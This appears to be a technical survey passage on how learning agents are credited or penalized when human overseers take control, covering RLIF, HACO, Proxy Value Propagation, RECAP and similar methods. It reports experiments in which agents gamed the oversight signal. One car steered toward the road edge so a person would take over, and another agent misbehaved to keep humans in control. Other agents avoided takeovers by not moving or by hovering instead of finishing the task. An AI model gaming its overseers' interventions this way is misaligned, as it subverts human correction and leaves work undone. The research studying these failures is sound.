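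### When the overseer's probabilities are unknown

Without such an arrangement, the denominator of the ratio is mostly guesswork. Precup and colleagues note that their importance-sampling methods need a behavior policy that depends only on the current state and is given as explicit probabilities, and that neither condition may hold for complex agents. A person who straightened the plug, for example, can't report how likely they were to do so.

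The 0.8 in the example also took for granted that the overseer would step in. Teegavarapu and colleagues write the behavior policy as a mixture, in which g is the probability of a takeover and π<sub>h</sub> is the overseer's own policy:

g × π<sub>h</sub>(a) + (1 − g) × π(a)

If g is 0.75 at step 7, the chance of straightening is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625, and the ratio rises from 0.125 to 0.16. Since g depends on the last several steps, a model of the overseer based only on the current state will get g wrong. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people may correct a robot using a different strategy from the one it has learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. The robot's probability of taking those actions is close to 0, so the episode's weight is too, even if the robot could have recovered in its own way.

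One could try to learn the takeover probabilities from data. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded who took each step in 400 sessions in which 20 people completed web tasks with an agent. They then trained language models to predict, before each agent action, whether the person would step in. Some people rarely took over but kept control once they had it, while others stepped in briefly and gave it back, so using one takeover probability for everyone would be wrong. The models give a yes-or-no answer, which is enough to decide when to ask the user, but reweighting needs an accurate probability. If the true chance of a takeover is 95% and the model's estimate is 90%, the weight on an unassisted attempt is 10 instead of 20.

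A program that decides when to involve a person could log its probability of doing so. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes such a program, a monitor that can pause a coding agent before an action and ask a human a question. But unless the monitor makes some of its decisions at random, the log will contain no unassisted attempts from the states where it always pauses.

Two methods reduce the dependence on these probabilities. The doubly robust estimator that Farajtabar and colleagues build on combines the weights with a model's predictions, and is right on average if either is correct. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that the robot alone would succeed in 12 of the 40 hard attempts (30%). For the 10 unassisted ones, it predicts 3 successes when there were 2. Multiplying that error of −1 by the correct weight of 4 gives −4, which lowers the estimate from 12 to the correct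 number, 8. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 20%, but the designer uses a weight of 2. The model makes no error on the 10 unassisted attempts, so the wrong weight multiplies zero and the estimate is still 8. If the model predicts 30% and the weight is 2, the estimate is 12 − 2 = 10, which makes the estimated overall success rate 67%.

Tree backup, also from Precup and colleagues, leaves out the overseer's probabilities and multiplies by the agent's own probability of each action instead of a ratio. It is therefore safe to use when the overseer's policy is unknown, as long as the overseer keeps trying every action, but it shrinks credit even for steps the agent controlled. If the robot chose each of its own actions with probability 0.8, the factor from step 10 back to the tilt would be 0.8⁴ × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.008. Q-learning's one-step update doesn't need the overseer's probabilities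 either, but it estimates the value of the best policy rather than the agent's current one.

### Masking the user's text

Developers of language-model agents mostly use a simpler method. A session transcript mixes the agent's text with text from users and tools. Developers give each token a mask value of 1 if the agent produced it and 0 otherwise, then train the model only on tokens marked 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that without the mask, the model learns to predict a search engine's output as if it were the model's own choice.

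Masked text stays visible to the model. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, keeps query results in the context so that later turns can use them, but excludes them from both the loss and the importance ratio. That ratio, which is standard in training language models, compares the current model with the slightly older version that wrote the text. It doesn't correct for a takeover because it doesn't compare the model with the user.

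Masking removes the user's actions from the update, but not their effect on the outcome. Suppose a coding agent breaks a function, the user repairs it by hand, the agent finishes the task and the tests pass. The user's repair gets no credit, but the edit that broke the function gets the same positive credit as the rest of the agent's work.

Masking is correct if the user will always be there. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the agent's tokens and of everything else, including the user's actions. Training changes only the agent's probabilities, so the other terms drop out of the gradient. Masking therefore gives the right gradient for J<sup>mix</sup>, the joint success of the agent and the user, but generally not for the success of the agent alone.

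In the log of 100 attempts, 31 of the 40 attempts with trouble succeeded, or 77.5%, compared with 88% of all attempts. Masked training would therefore give getting into trouble an average credit of −0.105. The robot alone would succeed in 20% of attempts with trouble and 65% of all attempts, which makes the credit −0.45. If the overseer took over in all 40 and kept succeeding 29 times in 30, masked training would slightly favor getting into trouble, because those attempts would succeed 96.7% of the time and trouble-free ones 95%.

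Users of coding agents often change the code themselves. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, found code changes attributed to the user in 59% of the real coding sessions they analyzed. They then tested nine models by inserting small, plausible edits that conflicted with the task, each with a message attributing it to the user. The share of tasks the models completed fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, and the conflicting code remained at the end of 63.3% of the failed runs.

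The mask would cover the user's message in such a session, but training on the failure would still penalize the agent for a fault the user introduced. The agent deserves some of that penalty, because a capable agent can usually notice a bad edit and work around it. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 1.8 points and GPT 5.5 only 1.3, while Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5.

A user can also edit a file without telling the agent, and the transcript may then omit the edit. Zhang proves that this kind of hidden state can leave even the sign of an action's credit undetermined. In the proof, a hidden coin flip decides which of two actions the agent takes, and every logged episode succeeds. The log is equally consistent with one action raising the chance of success by half and with the same action lowering it by half, so reweighting the episodes cannot determine which is true.

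### Training on sessions with users

As of late 2026, no published method appears to assign credit across a user's takeover of a language-model agent. In robotics, Fang and colleagues do this for vision-language-action models, using the log of who had control. The closest methods for language models learn from what users say or mix in text from another source.

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) score everything an agent does between two user messages as a unit, based on the user's next reaction. A confirmation counts as +1, a vague reply as 0 and a challenge as −1. They compare these scores across several attempts at the same task and add the result, at half weight, to the credit from the final outcome. An early error can then get less credit than its later repair, even if the task succeeds.

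Average success over nine customer-service test domains rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. When Zhao and colleagues shifted the reactions by one turn or randomized them, the gain disappeared. Most of the gain came from telecom tasks, in which the user operates the device, although the training tasks came from airlines and retail. A language model simulated the users and labeled its own reactions, which real customers don't do. The method scores only the latest unit, so if a user notices an error three exchanges late, as the overseer in the plug episode does three steps late, it penalizes the wrong actions.

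*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trains agents on users' replies, but extracts more information from them. A separate model scores each agent turn using the user's next message. If that message contains a correction, such as that the agent should have checked a file first, the separate model also turns it into a short hint. Training then moves the agent's original word choices toward those its model would make with the hint added to the context. The agent thus learns what to change as well as whether it did badly, but the user is still only commenting on its work.

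Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) come nearer to mixing two authors in one training run. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, they train a mathematical reasoning model on seven of its own solutions to each problem and one from a stronger model. They weight the outside solution by an importance ratio, the learner's probability of each token divided by the stronger model's. For convenience, they set the stronger model's probability to 1, partly because the two models tokenize text differently, so the ratio is just the learner's probability. A token that the learner would write 1% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the learner mostly picked up what it already tended to write. Reshaping the weights raised that one to about 0.08, and the method scored 6.4 points higher on average than earlier methods across six mathematics benchmarks. The unknown probability of a user's edits could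 also be set to 1, but the weights could then no longer be used to estimate how the agent would do alone.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, found importance weighting unstable for text very unlike the learner's own. They instead gave the model the opening of a correct solution, masked it, and trained the model to finish. On some problems, accuracy stayed near zero until the opening included a key idea and then jumped, which directly shows that masked text affects the outcome. They also trained on the same problems without the opening, and proved that the best policy for the mixture is also best for the unaided problems. The proof assumes that the model could in principle have written the openings itself. That assumption would fail if a user typed in a password the model didn't know, or if a person made a movement that the robot lacked the dexterity to make.

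In Setlur and colleagues' method, the outside text always comes first, so the model has no earlier actions that could receive credit for it. In a takeover, the agent has usually acted before the user steps in, and masking assigns the wrong credit to those earlier actions. *InT* (2026) targets mistakes in the middle of a solution, but the model itself proposes the "interventions", which replace single reasoning steps, and no person takes control.

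## The case for counting a takeover against the agent

Ignoring takeovers and reweighting for them both aim to remove the overseer's decision to step in from the score, whereas *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes that decision the entire score. The robot loses a point each time a person takes over and gets no reward for finishing its task, so it learns to act in ways that lead to fewer takeovers.

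Luo and colleagues argue that people can usually spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. They imagine a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver will learn to brake hard at the last moment rather than to avoid such situations. The decision to step in is a more useful training signal than the braking, because it shows that the car had already gone wrong. The same applies to robot arms, which people often steer clumsily by remote control.

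### Where the penalty falls

In each round of RLIF, the robot runs its current policy while a person watches. If the person takes over at step *t*, the transition from step *t* − 1, the last one the robot controlled, gets a reward of −1. Every other transition gets 0, including the person's own. The person can keep control for a few steps, hand it back, and take over again later in the episode. All the transitions go into one dataset, and a standard off-policy learner trains on it.

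In the plug episode the overseer takes over at step 7, so the −1 falls on step 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are:

| Step | What happens | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good approach | −0.59 |
| 2 | Good approach | −0.66 |
| 3 | Good approach | −0.73 |
| 4 | Tilt | −0.81 |
| 5 | Futile push | −0.90 |
| 6 | Futile push | −1 |
| 7–10 | Correction and insertion | 0 |

The tilt was the mistake, but it gets less blame than the pushing that followed. The first step gets −0.59 even though nothing was wrong with it. The insertion at step 10 gets no credit.

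Averaging over many episodes removes much of this error. Suppose the robot tilts one plug in five, and the overseer takes over after nine out of ten tilts and at no other time. The average return is then 0.9 × (−0.81), or about −0.73, for tilting and 0 for not tilting. The average across all episodes is −0.15, so tilting has an advantage of −0.58. Step 1 is the same in every episode, so its advantage is 0. A more reliable overseer makes the harm of tilting easier to detect under RLIF, whereas reliable rescues hide that harm when every step shares the final outcome. If the robot learns to straighten the plug before the overseer takes over, the penalty disappears, and the rule no longer discourages tilting.

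### What the method assumes about the overseer

The simulated overseer in Luo and colleagues' experiments has a policy for acting and a separate value function, Q<sup>ref</sup>, for judging the agent. It takes over with probability β, for example 0.95, whenever

Q<sup>ref</sup>(s, overseer's action) > Q<sup>ref</sup>(s, agent's action) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. The tolerance δ sets how much worse the agent's action has to be. The overseer's judgment can be much better than its skill, as with a person who can tell that a robot is fumbling but would fumble too.

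The theoretical guarantee depends on this difference. Let V\* be the best achievable value, V<sup>exp</sup> the value of the overseer's own policy, and V<sup>ref</sup> the value of the policy behind the overseer's judgment. The policy that RLIF learns falls short of V\* by at most

min(V\* − V<sup>ref</sup>, V\* − V<sup>exp</sup>) + δε / (1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the overseer's action or the reference action, whichever is more often. For DAgger, a family of methods that train a robot to copy an expert's actions in the situations the robot gets into, the first term is just V\* − V<sup>exp</sup>.

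Suppose the best possible score is 1, the overseer can score 0.6 by hand, and the overseer's judgment matches a policy that scores 0.95. The first term is then 0.4 for DAgger and 0.05 for RLIF. The second term is the same for both methods if ε is the same. It can be large, for example 0.2 when δ is 0.01, ε is 0.2 and γ is 0.99. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but the formulas compare only worst cases, so RLIF could still do worse on a particular task.

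The proof also assumes that the overseer takes over in response to the agent's current action, as the simulated overseer does. A person who waits two steps to see whether pushing works violates this assumption.

### Results with simulated and real overseers

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. Each task had overseers of three skill levels. With the least skilled overseers, the scores were as follows, where 100 is roughly the level of a good reference policy, or a perfect success rate for the pen:

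| Task | Overseer's own level | RLIF | Best DAgger variant | Copying the starting data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 29 | 54 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 20 | 44 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 25 | 65 |

The DAgger variants did worse than a robot that got no corrections, presumably because they copied bad corrections. RLIF's lead over plain copying was large for walking and hopping, but for the pen task it was within the variation between runs. With skilled overseers, RLIF's lead over DAgger was smaller, and in one case, walking with the strongest overseer, a DAgger variant scored 113 to RLIF's 109.

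The overseer's judgment mattered more than its skill. In the walking task, RLIF scored 103 with an unskilled overseer who judged well, 34 with an equally unskilled one who judged badly, and 79 with a skilled one who judged badly.

Random takeovers lowered the average score from 78 to 35 for the pen and from 104 to 67 for walking, but only from 109 to 91 for hopping. Surprisingly, random penalties still work to some extent, probably because only the robot's own steps risk a penalty, while the starting data and most of the overseer's steps have a reward of 0. The learner may drift toward the demonstrated behavior even if the takeovers are timed at random.

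RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, using a real robot arm supervised by a person. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate after seven rounds. Training for each task began with five imperfect demonstrations.

### What it means when nobody takes over

RLIF had a predecessor that used the absence of takeovers more directly. In 2020, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, assumed that an overseer leaves the robot alone as long as it is doing well enough, even if the overseer would have acted differently. Their method sorts the steps of an episode into three groups:

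- "Good enough" steps are those in the earlier part of the robot's segment, when the overseer saw no need to step in.
- Bad steps are those in the last part of that segment. The designer can add the first part of the correction, since the overseer starts from a bad situation.
- Intervention steps are all those the overseer controls, and the robot should copy them.

The learner fits a cost to each action. The cost must be below a threshold for good-enough steps and above it for bad steps, and the overseer's actions must cost less than the alternatives in the same state. The method labels steps directly instead of spreading a penalty backwards, so the result depends on where the designer marks the start of the bad part. If the designer marks the last third of the robot's six steps as bad, the tilt at step 4 counts as good enough. If the designer marks the last half, the method correctly labels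 steps 4 to 6 as bad and steps 1 to 3 as good enough, but the designer would have to know in advance how late the overseer reacts.

Spencer and colleagues tested this on a real and a simulated driving task. The learner learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute's worth. They contrast their method with HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to take over and the learner trains only on the corrections. An HG-DAgger learner learns how to recover from the edge of the track but not that it should stay near the middle. *MILE* (2025) points out that methods like these use the absence of a takeover without modeling why the person held back, and proposes a model of that decision.

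### Charging the agent while copying the overseer

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) trains a simulated car with HACO, a method that uses two value functions and no reward from the environment. The first, a proxy value, is higher for the person's action than for the action it replaced. The second estimates the future penalty for takeovers. The car learns to choose actions that raise the first and lower the second, and it gets a bonus for varying its actions when the person does not take over.

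HACO charges for a takeover only at its first step, and the cost depends on how much the two actions differ:

cost = 1 − cosine of the angle between the car's action and the person's action

The cost is 0 if the car is already steering the way the person wants, and 2 if it is steering and accelerating in exactly the opposite direction. Li and colleagues chose this formula because people react late, and the car may already be correcting itself by the time they grab the wheel.

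In the main experiment, a person sat at a steering wheel while the car practised on 50 road scenes, and the car then drove alone on 50 new ones. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, of which the person controlled about 8,300. The car trained with HACO reached its destination in 83% of test drives, compared with 82% for the best conventional learner and 4% for HG-DAgger. The conventional learner had a hand-written reward and a million training steps, and it had about 2,770 collisions during training, compared with 30 for HACO.

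When Li and colleagues also removed the penalty for takeovers, the car drove straight for the edge of the road. It had learned to make the person take over, because the person's actions had high values. An agent that gets credit for what happens during a takeover, but no penalty for causing one, has a reason to cause more. The result is good evidence that some kind of penalty is needed, although it comes from a single run.

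Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, ran into the same problem when they gave a reward of +1 for every step under human control. Their agent misbehaved constantly to keep people in control. They could not add a reward of −1 for the agent's overridden actions, because those actions were never carried out and so have no next state to learn from. Their solution, first presented in 2023, sets values instead of rewards. At each step of a takeover, the learner moves its value for the person's action toward +1 and its value for the agent's proposed action toward −1. Bootstrapping with a reward of 0 then spreads these values to the steps where the agent acted alone.

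For the plug robot, straightening at steps 7 and 8 gets +1 and the proposed pushing gets −1. The way these values spread to earlier steps is less helpful. The best value at step 7 is now +1, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the push at step 6 gets a target of +0.9 and the tilt gets +0.73. The −1 for pushing at step 7 should also lower the value of pushing at step 6, because the two steps look alike to the robot, but nothing similar lowers the value of the tilt. The same leak of credit led Teegavarapu and colleagues to use two value functions.

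In driving, the method worked well anyway. Each experiment had a real person supervising, with a keyboard, gamepad or steering wheel. In two simulators, the share of test drives that reached the destination was:

| Method | MetaDrive, 40,000–51,000 steps | CARLA, 24,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy Value Propagation | 86% | 73% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression (copying, with extra weight on corrections) | 47% | 60% |
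| HG-DAgger | 5% | 47% |
| HACO | 14% | 40% |

The method also learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V in 16 minutes, with 1,200 steps of human control. When Peng and colleagues switched off bootstrapping, success in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%, so the spread it produces does more good than harm there. In a user study, people rated the method 4.7 out of 5 for low stress and HACO 2.3. They found HACO's randomly varying actions tiring to watch, and Peng and colleagues' agent has no such randomness.

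HACO's 14% is far below the 83% that Li and colleagues measured earlier in the same simulator. The later test used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, and the comparison methods had few runs because human time was scarce. With so few people and runs, the ranking of the methods is more credible than the size of the gaps between them.

### Predicting the next takeover

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, use takeovers to train a predictor. Their system, WHIRL, controls a robot arm with a 16-joint hand. It includes a small world model, a network that predicts the next state, the reward, whether the episode will end and whether the operator will take over at the next step. The policy then gets a separate score for each action it considers:

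predicted reward − predicted chance of ending − 0.4 × predicted chance of a takeover − uncertainty

Predicted takeovers affect the policy directly but are not part of the value function. Yin and colleagues excluded them because the prediction describes the operator, not the task. If it were included in the reward, the operator's habits would affect the value of every earlier state through bootstrapping, and the robot might learn to avoid harmless positions on the way to an object.

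With a perfect predictor, the push at step 6 of the plug episode would lose 0.4. Step 1 would lose nothing, which improves on RLIF's −0.59. But the tilt would lose nothing either, because no takeover comes at step 5. The robot would have to learn from the task reward that tilting is a mistake.

One operator supervised all the training, with a fixed rule to take over only when the hand was about to leave its workspace or had lost the object. The robot then worked alone in 20 or 30 trials per task:

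| Task | Same method without the world model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick and place | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Pull a drawer | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Open drawer, place object, close drawer | 12/20 | 17/20 |

By the end of training on the drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps with WHIRL and 11.3% without the world model. When Yin and colleagues kept the world model but set the takeover term to 0 on two tasks, takeovers declined more slowly. They did not report success rates for that version, so WHIRL's better success rates could come largely from the rest of the world model. Each method had only one training run per task.

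### Takeovers that no mistake caused

People also take over out of caution, boredom or habit. If these takeovers are unrelated to what the robot is doing, they mostly add noise, because they add about the same penalty to every action. Luo and colleagues rely on this when they require only that takeovers correlate with bad actions.

The overseer's caution is harder to deal with because it depends on the situation. Suppose the overseer takes control half the time whenever the plug comes within a centimetre of the socket, however well the robot is doing. The robot is then penalised 0.5 on average for approaching the socket and not at all for staying away. More data will not correct this bias. Yin and colleagues limit how far it spreads by keeping the takeover signal away from the value function. They acknowledge that their predictor still learns the operator's habits and may need recalibrating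 for a more cautious or less cautious person.

Later experiments with people also cast doubt on the simulated overseers in RLIF. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that when people took over, the agent's current action was about as close in quality to the best available one as at other times. They then had four people supervise two simulated tasks with six learning methods. RLIF failed to learn within the allotted steps, as did HIL-SERL, a later method by Luo and others that learns from a task reward and adds the overseer's actions to the data. Simulated overseers that react to single bad actions also predicted the six methods' ranking with people less well than ones that react to stalled progress. RLIF's scores in simulation therefore probably overstate how well it works with human overseers.

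*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also penalizes takeovers, giving the robot +10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. The same operator may react to the same failure at quite different moments, so one action can lead to very different returns. An action that yields +10 half the time and −1 the other half has the same average return as one that always yields 4.5. GAINS therefore learns the whole distribution of returns rather than only the average. Before each move, it samples several actions and picks the one whose less favorable outcomes are best.

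In simulation, people chose when to take over and a trained policy made the corrections. On the task that was hardest to do safely, arranging boxes without pushing them out of bounds, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 44% improvement on RLIF and 67% on HIL-SERL. RLIF therefore did better than HIL-SERL, which does not use the timing of takeovers, and this supports RLIF's basic idea. On a real robot, GAINS exceeded 90% success within an hour on both picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. RLIF did poorly on the USB plug, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the operators reacted late or wrongly because they could not see the contact well.

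### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

Penalizing takeovers rewards the agent for anything that prevents them. When Li and colleagues replaced their cosine cost with a flat cost of 1 per takeover, the car never moved from its starting point in testing. They attribute this to late takeovers, which had penalized the car for correct driving. Under RLIF, a plug-insertion robot that waits beside the socket forever gets a return of 0, the same as for a perfect insertion, unless the overseer steps in. Real overseers give some protection against this because some of them step in when progress stalls, which an overseer concerned only with safety would not do.

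*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* analyzes when the penalty is enough. If the overseer steps in whenever an action differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids takeovers, so the robot has to find it. But many policies, including useless ones, avoid takeovers if the overseer steps in only to prevent one particular disaster. RLIF doesn't favor any of these policies over the others, except that its learner encourages randomness. In the study, a simulated lander trained with RLIF stayed in the air because the overseer stepped in only when it descended too fast near the ground.

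Luo and colleagues' reply depends on their assumption that the overseer judges actions by how well they serve the task. The other methods add a second source of guidance. HACO and Proxy Value Propagation favor the overseer's actions, while GAINS and WHIRL include a reward for success.

The geometry paper offers a remedy for cases with no task reward. Its method, RIFT, starts from a policy that already knows something about the task, such as one trained on demonstrations, and charges the agent for departing from it as well as for takeovers. The agent maximizes

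−(takeovers) − ω × (difference from the starting policy)

where ω is a small weight. RIFT landed successfully under the overseer that had kept RLIF in the air. It also held up when the simulated overseer reacted late, whereas RLIF got worse. The overseers in these tests were all simulated. RIFT also depends on what the starting policy knows. In one test the starting policy had learned from takeover penalties alone and succeeded in nearly half its attempts, and further training with RIFT barely changed that.

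## The case for crediting the overseer's corrections

RLIF learns from the moment of a takeover and gives no credit for what the person does next. Other methods treat the correction as the most useful part of the episode, because it shows the robot what to do in a situation that its own mistakes led to. Ordinary demonstrations rarely cover such situations, since skilled operators avoid them. A robot exploring by trial and error may take a long time to find a way out.

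### From copying corrections to reinforcement learning

The idea goes back to DAgger, the copying method that served as RLIF's main comparison. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger to keep errors from compounding. Suppose a robot copies an expert's recorded actions and gets a fraction ε of them wrong. After its first error, it may be in a situation the expert never met, where it is more likely to make another. Over T steps, the extra cost can reach T²ε. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and a cost of at most 1 per step, the extra cost can reach 100, which means the robot could go wrong at every step.

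DAgger runs the robot's own policy, has the expert say what to do in each situation the robot reaches, adds these answers to the training data and retrains the policy. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 3, the limit in the example falls from 100 to about 3.

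In plain DAgger, the robot may not carry out the action the expert names. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this makes people worse at naming actions, because they rely on feeling how a machine responds. The HG-DAgger method therefore gives the person uninterrupted control until they choose to hand it back. In a test where a real car had to weave between simulated parked cars, the car trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. With DAgger it had one collision and left the road once, and with plain copying it had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that the car drove too little for these differences to be statistically reliable.

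In the plug episode, HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy the overseer's straightening at steps 7 and 8. It discards the other eight steps, so it assigns no blame for the tilt or credit for the good approach. The robot also cannot learn to straighten plugs better than the overseer does, because it has no measure of success other than matching the overseer.

HIL-SERL keeps the corrections but replaces copying with reinforcement learning. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's two stores of data. One begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other collects data during training. The robot's own steps go only into the second, but the overseer's corrections go into both. Each training batch takes half its steps from each store.

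This makes the learner train on corrections more often. Suppose the second store holds 10,000 steps, of which 1,000 are corrections, and the first holds the same 1,000 corrections plus 2,000 steps of demonstrations. The learner then samples each correction step more than four times as often as each of the robot's own steps. However, the data doesn't label corrections as good. Their value depends on the task reward, which the robot gets when an image classifier detects that it has finished.

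HIL-SERL succeeded in every test trial on all its tasks, which included assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. Training usually took 1 to 2.5 hours. Imitation learning, mostly HG-DAgger with a similar number of corrections, averaged 49.7% success. To see whether corrections were necessary, Luo and colleagues removed them and gave the robot 200 demonstrations instead. Success fell from 100% to 48% for inserting a memory card and to 0% for assembling a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. This is strong evidence that, for some tasks, corrections contain something that even many more demonstrations do not.

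Later systems have kept the double storage. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used it for corrections from two automatic helpers as well as from people. One helper steers the robot back to a recorded demonstration, and the other carries out a programmed plan. Its results show that a useful correction doesn't have to come from a person. Over five tasks, success averaged 89.67% with a human intervention rate of 0.77%, compared with 83.67% and 54.03% for ordinary HIL-SERL.

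### RECAP's positive and negative labels

RECAP goes further than HIL-SERL by labeling every correction as good. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence used RECAP to train a vision-language-action model of the same name. The robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when necessary. The training data can include all of these attempts, along with demonstrations.

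RECAP first trains a value function. Each step gets a reward of −1, and a failed episode ends with a large additional penalty. In a successful episode, the return from any point is therefore minus the number of steps left. The value function learns to predict the return from each point using the camera images and the instruction. It is trained on the outcomes of whole episodes, without bootstrapping.

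RECAP then uses this function to estimate the advantage of each action:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value N steps later − value now

N is 50 when the model is learning a particular task. If the advantage is above a threshold, RECAP adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input. Otherwise, it adds "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. When the robot does the task after training, its input includes "Advantage: positive", so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training. RECAP can therefore use failed attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them.

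Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counts as positive. They lowered the share to 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, because the robot was already reliable at this task but slow. RECAP labels all corrections positive, regardless of the threshold, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable if experts always give good corrections.

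To apply this to the plug episode, suppose the robot tilts one plug in five. An untilted plug goes in two steps after the approach, and the overseer rescues every tilted one exactly as in the episode. At the start of step 4, there are then 2 steps left without a tilt and 7 with one, or 3 on average. After the tilt, there are 6 left. Looking one step ahead, the advantage of tilting is

−1 − 6 + 3 = −4

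Every other step in the episode has an advantage of 0. RECAP would therefore single out the real mistake, which is much better than crediting every step with the final outcome. The useless pushing looks neutral because the overseer always steps in after two pushes, so each push brings the rescue one step nearer. Straightening the plug also has an advantage of 0, but it gets a positive label.

### What RECAP achieved, and how much the corrections helped

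Amin and colleagues tested the model on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. For the espresso task, the robot had to grind and tamp the coffee, lock the filter into a commercial machine, extract a double shot and serve it, all within 200 seconds. Training the model on its own attempts and the corrections with RECAP more than doubled its successes per hour on espresso and the most varied laundry task, and roughly halved its failure rate on both. Success rates were above 90% on all the main tasks except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

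These results show that the whole method works, but no comparison removes only the corrections. Amin and colleagues used very different amounts of them:

| Task | Episodes without corrections | Episodes with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round | 0 |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Boxes | 600 per round | 360 per round |

For T-shirts and shorts, successes per hour rose by 50% over two rounds without any corrections. The robot had become almost as fast as the person supervising it, which made it hard to correct. In another experiment, the robot was trained with RECAP to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this took no intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether corrections contributed to the result.

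Amin and colleagues acknowledge that corrections are imperfect data. They call taking over disruptive and say that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality or improve subtle things such as the robot's overall speed. In their view, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it would not have tried, while its own attempts refine the details. This is hard to reconcile with labeling every correction positive. If an expert hesitates for two seconds before straightening the plug, the positive label teaches the robot to hesitate too.

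### Whose success does the value function measure?

RECAP's value function learns from episodes that the overseer may have rescued, so it partly measures how well the robot and the overseer do together, rather than how well the robot would do alone. This is an inference from the method. Amin and colleagues don't test it, but they describe the policy behind the data as a mixture of human behavior and earlier versions of the robot's policy.

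In the plug example, tilting adds only 4 steps because someone always corrects the plug's position. For a robot working alone, tilting lowers the chance of success by 0.7, so if a failure is penalized as 100 steps, the advantage should be roughly −70. The difference doesn't matter here because both figures give a negative label.

How the overseer's corrections are credited can matter when a robot has to choose between speed and safety. Suppose a careful way of inserting a plug always works and takes 10 steps. A hasty way takes 5 steps but jams the plug one time in four, and the overseer then needs 4 more steps to fix it. With the overseer there, the hasty way takes 6 steps on average, so it looks better than the careful one. A robot that learned to prefer the hasty way and then worked alone would fail a quarter of the time.

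In practice, the severity of the problem depends on how many episodes include a rescue. About half of the new espresso episodes did, but none of the T-shirt and shorts episodes did. The robot's success rate without help rose in both cases, so any bias was too small to cancel the benefits of training.

Luo and colleagues noticed a related problem with HIL-SERL. They advise against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, because the learner then overestimates its values, especially early in training. In theory this shouldn't happen, since HIL-SERL updates each value using the robot's own next action, as Safe Sarsa does. It probably happens because the network must estimate the results of the robot's actions in states where most of its data shows a person succeeding.

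A designer can find out how well a robot performs alone by withholding help for a while. Lin and colleagues regularly reserve a stretch of steps in which their automatic helpers do not act. They lengthen the stretch after several good performances and shorten it if the robot strays too far from the demonstrated path. They use the results to decide when to help, but a designer could also use such stretches to check a value function trained on rescued episodes.

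### A bonus that stays with the correction

Q-OIL gives each correction step a bonus on top of the task reward. The bonus encourages the robot to try what the person did, but the robot can still learn a different behavior if that earns more reward. Teegavarapu and colleagues chose this approach because people's corrections are often imperfect.

The two value functions, or critics, that keep the bonus from spreading to the steps before a takeover have different targets:

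task critic: r + γQ<sub>task</sub>(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + bonus + γQ<sub>task</sub>(s′, a′)

The next action, a′, comes from the robot's own policy. Both critics take the value of the next state from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus. The optimistic critic therefore adds the bonus only to the correction, not to earlier actions. The policy learns from the optimistic critic and, to a small extent, by copying the corrections.

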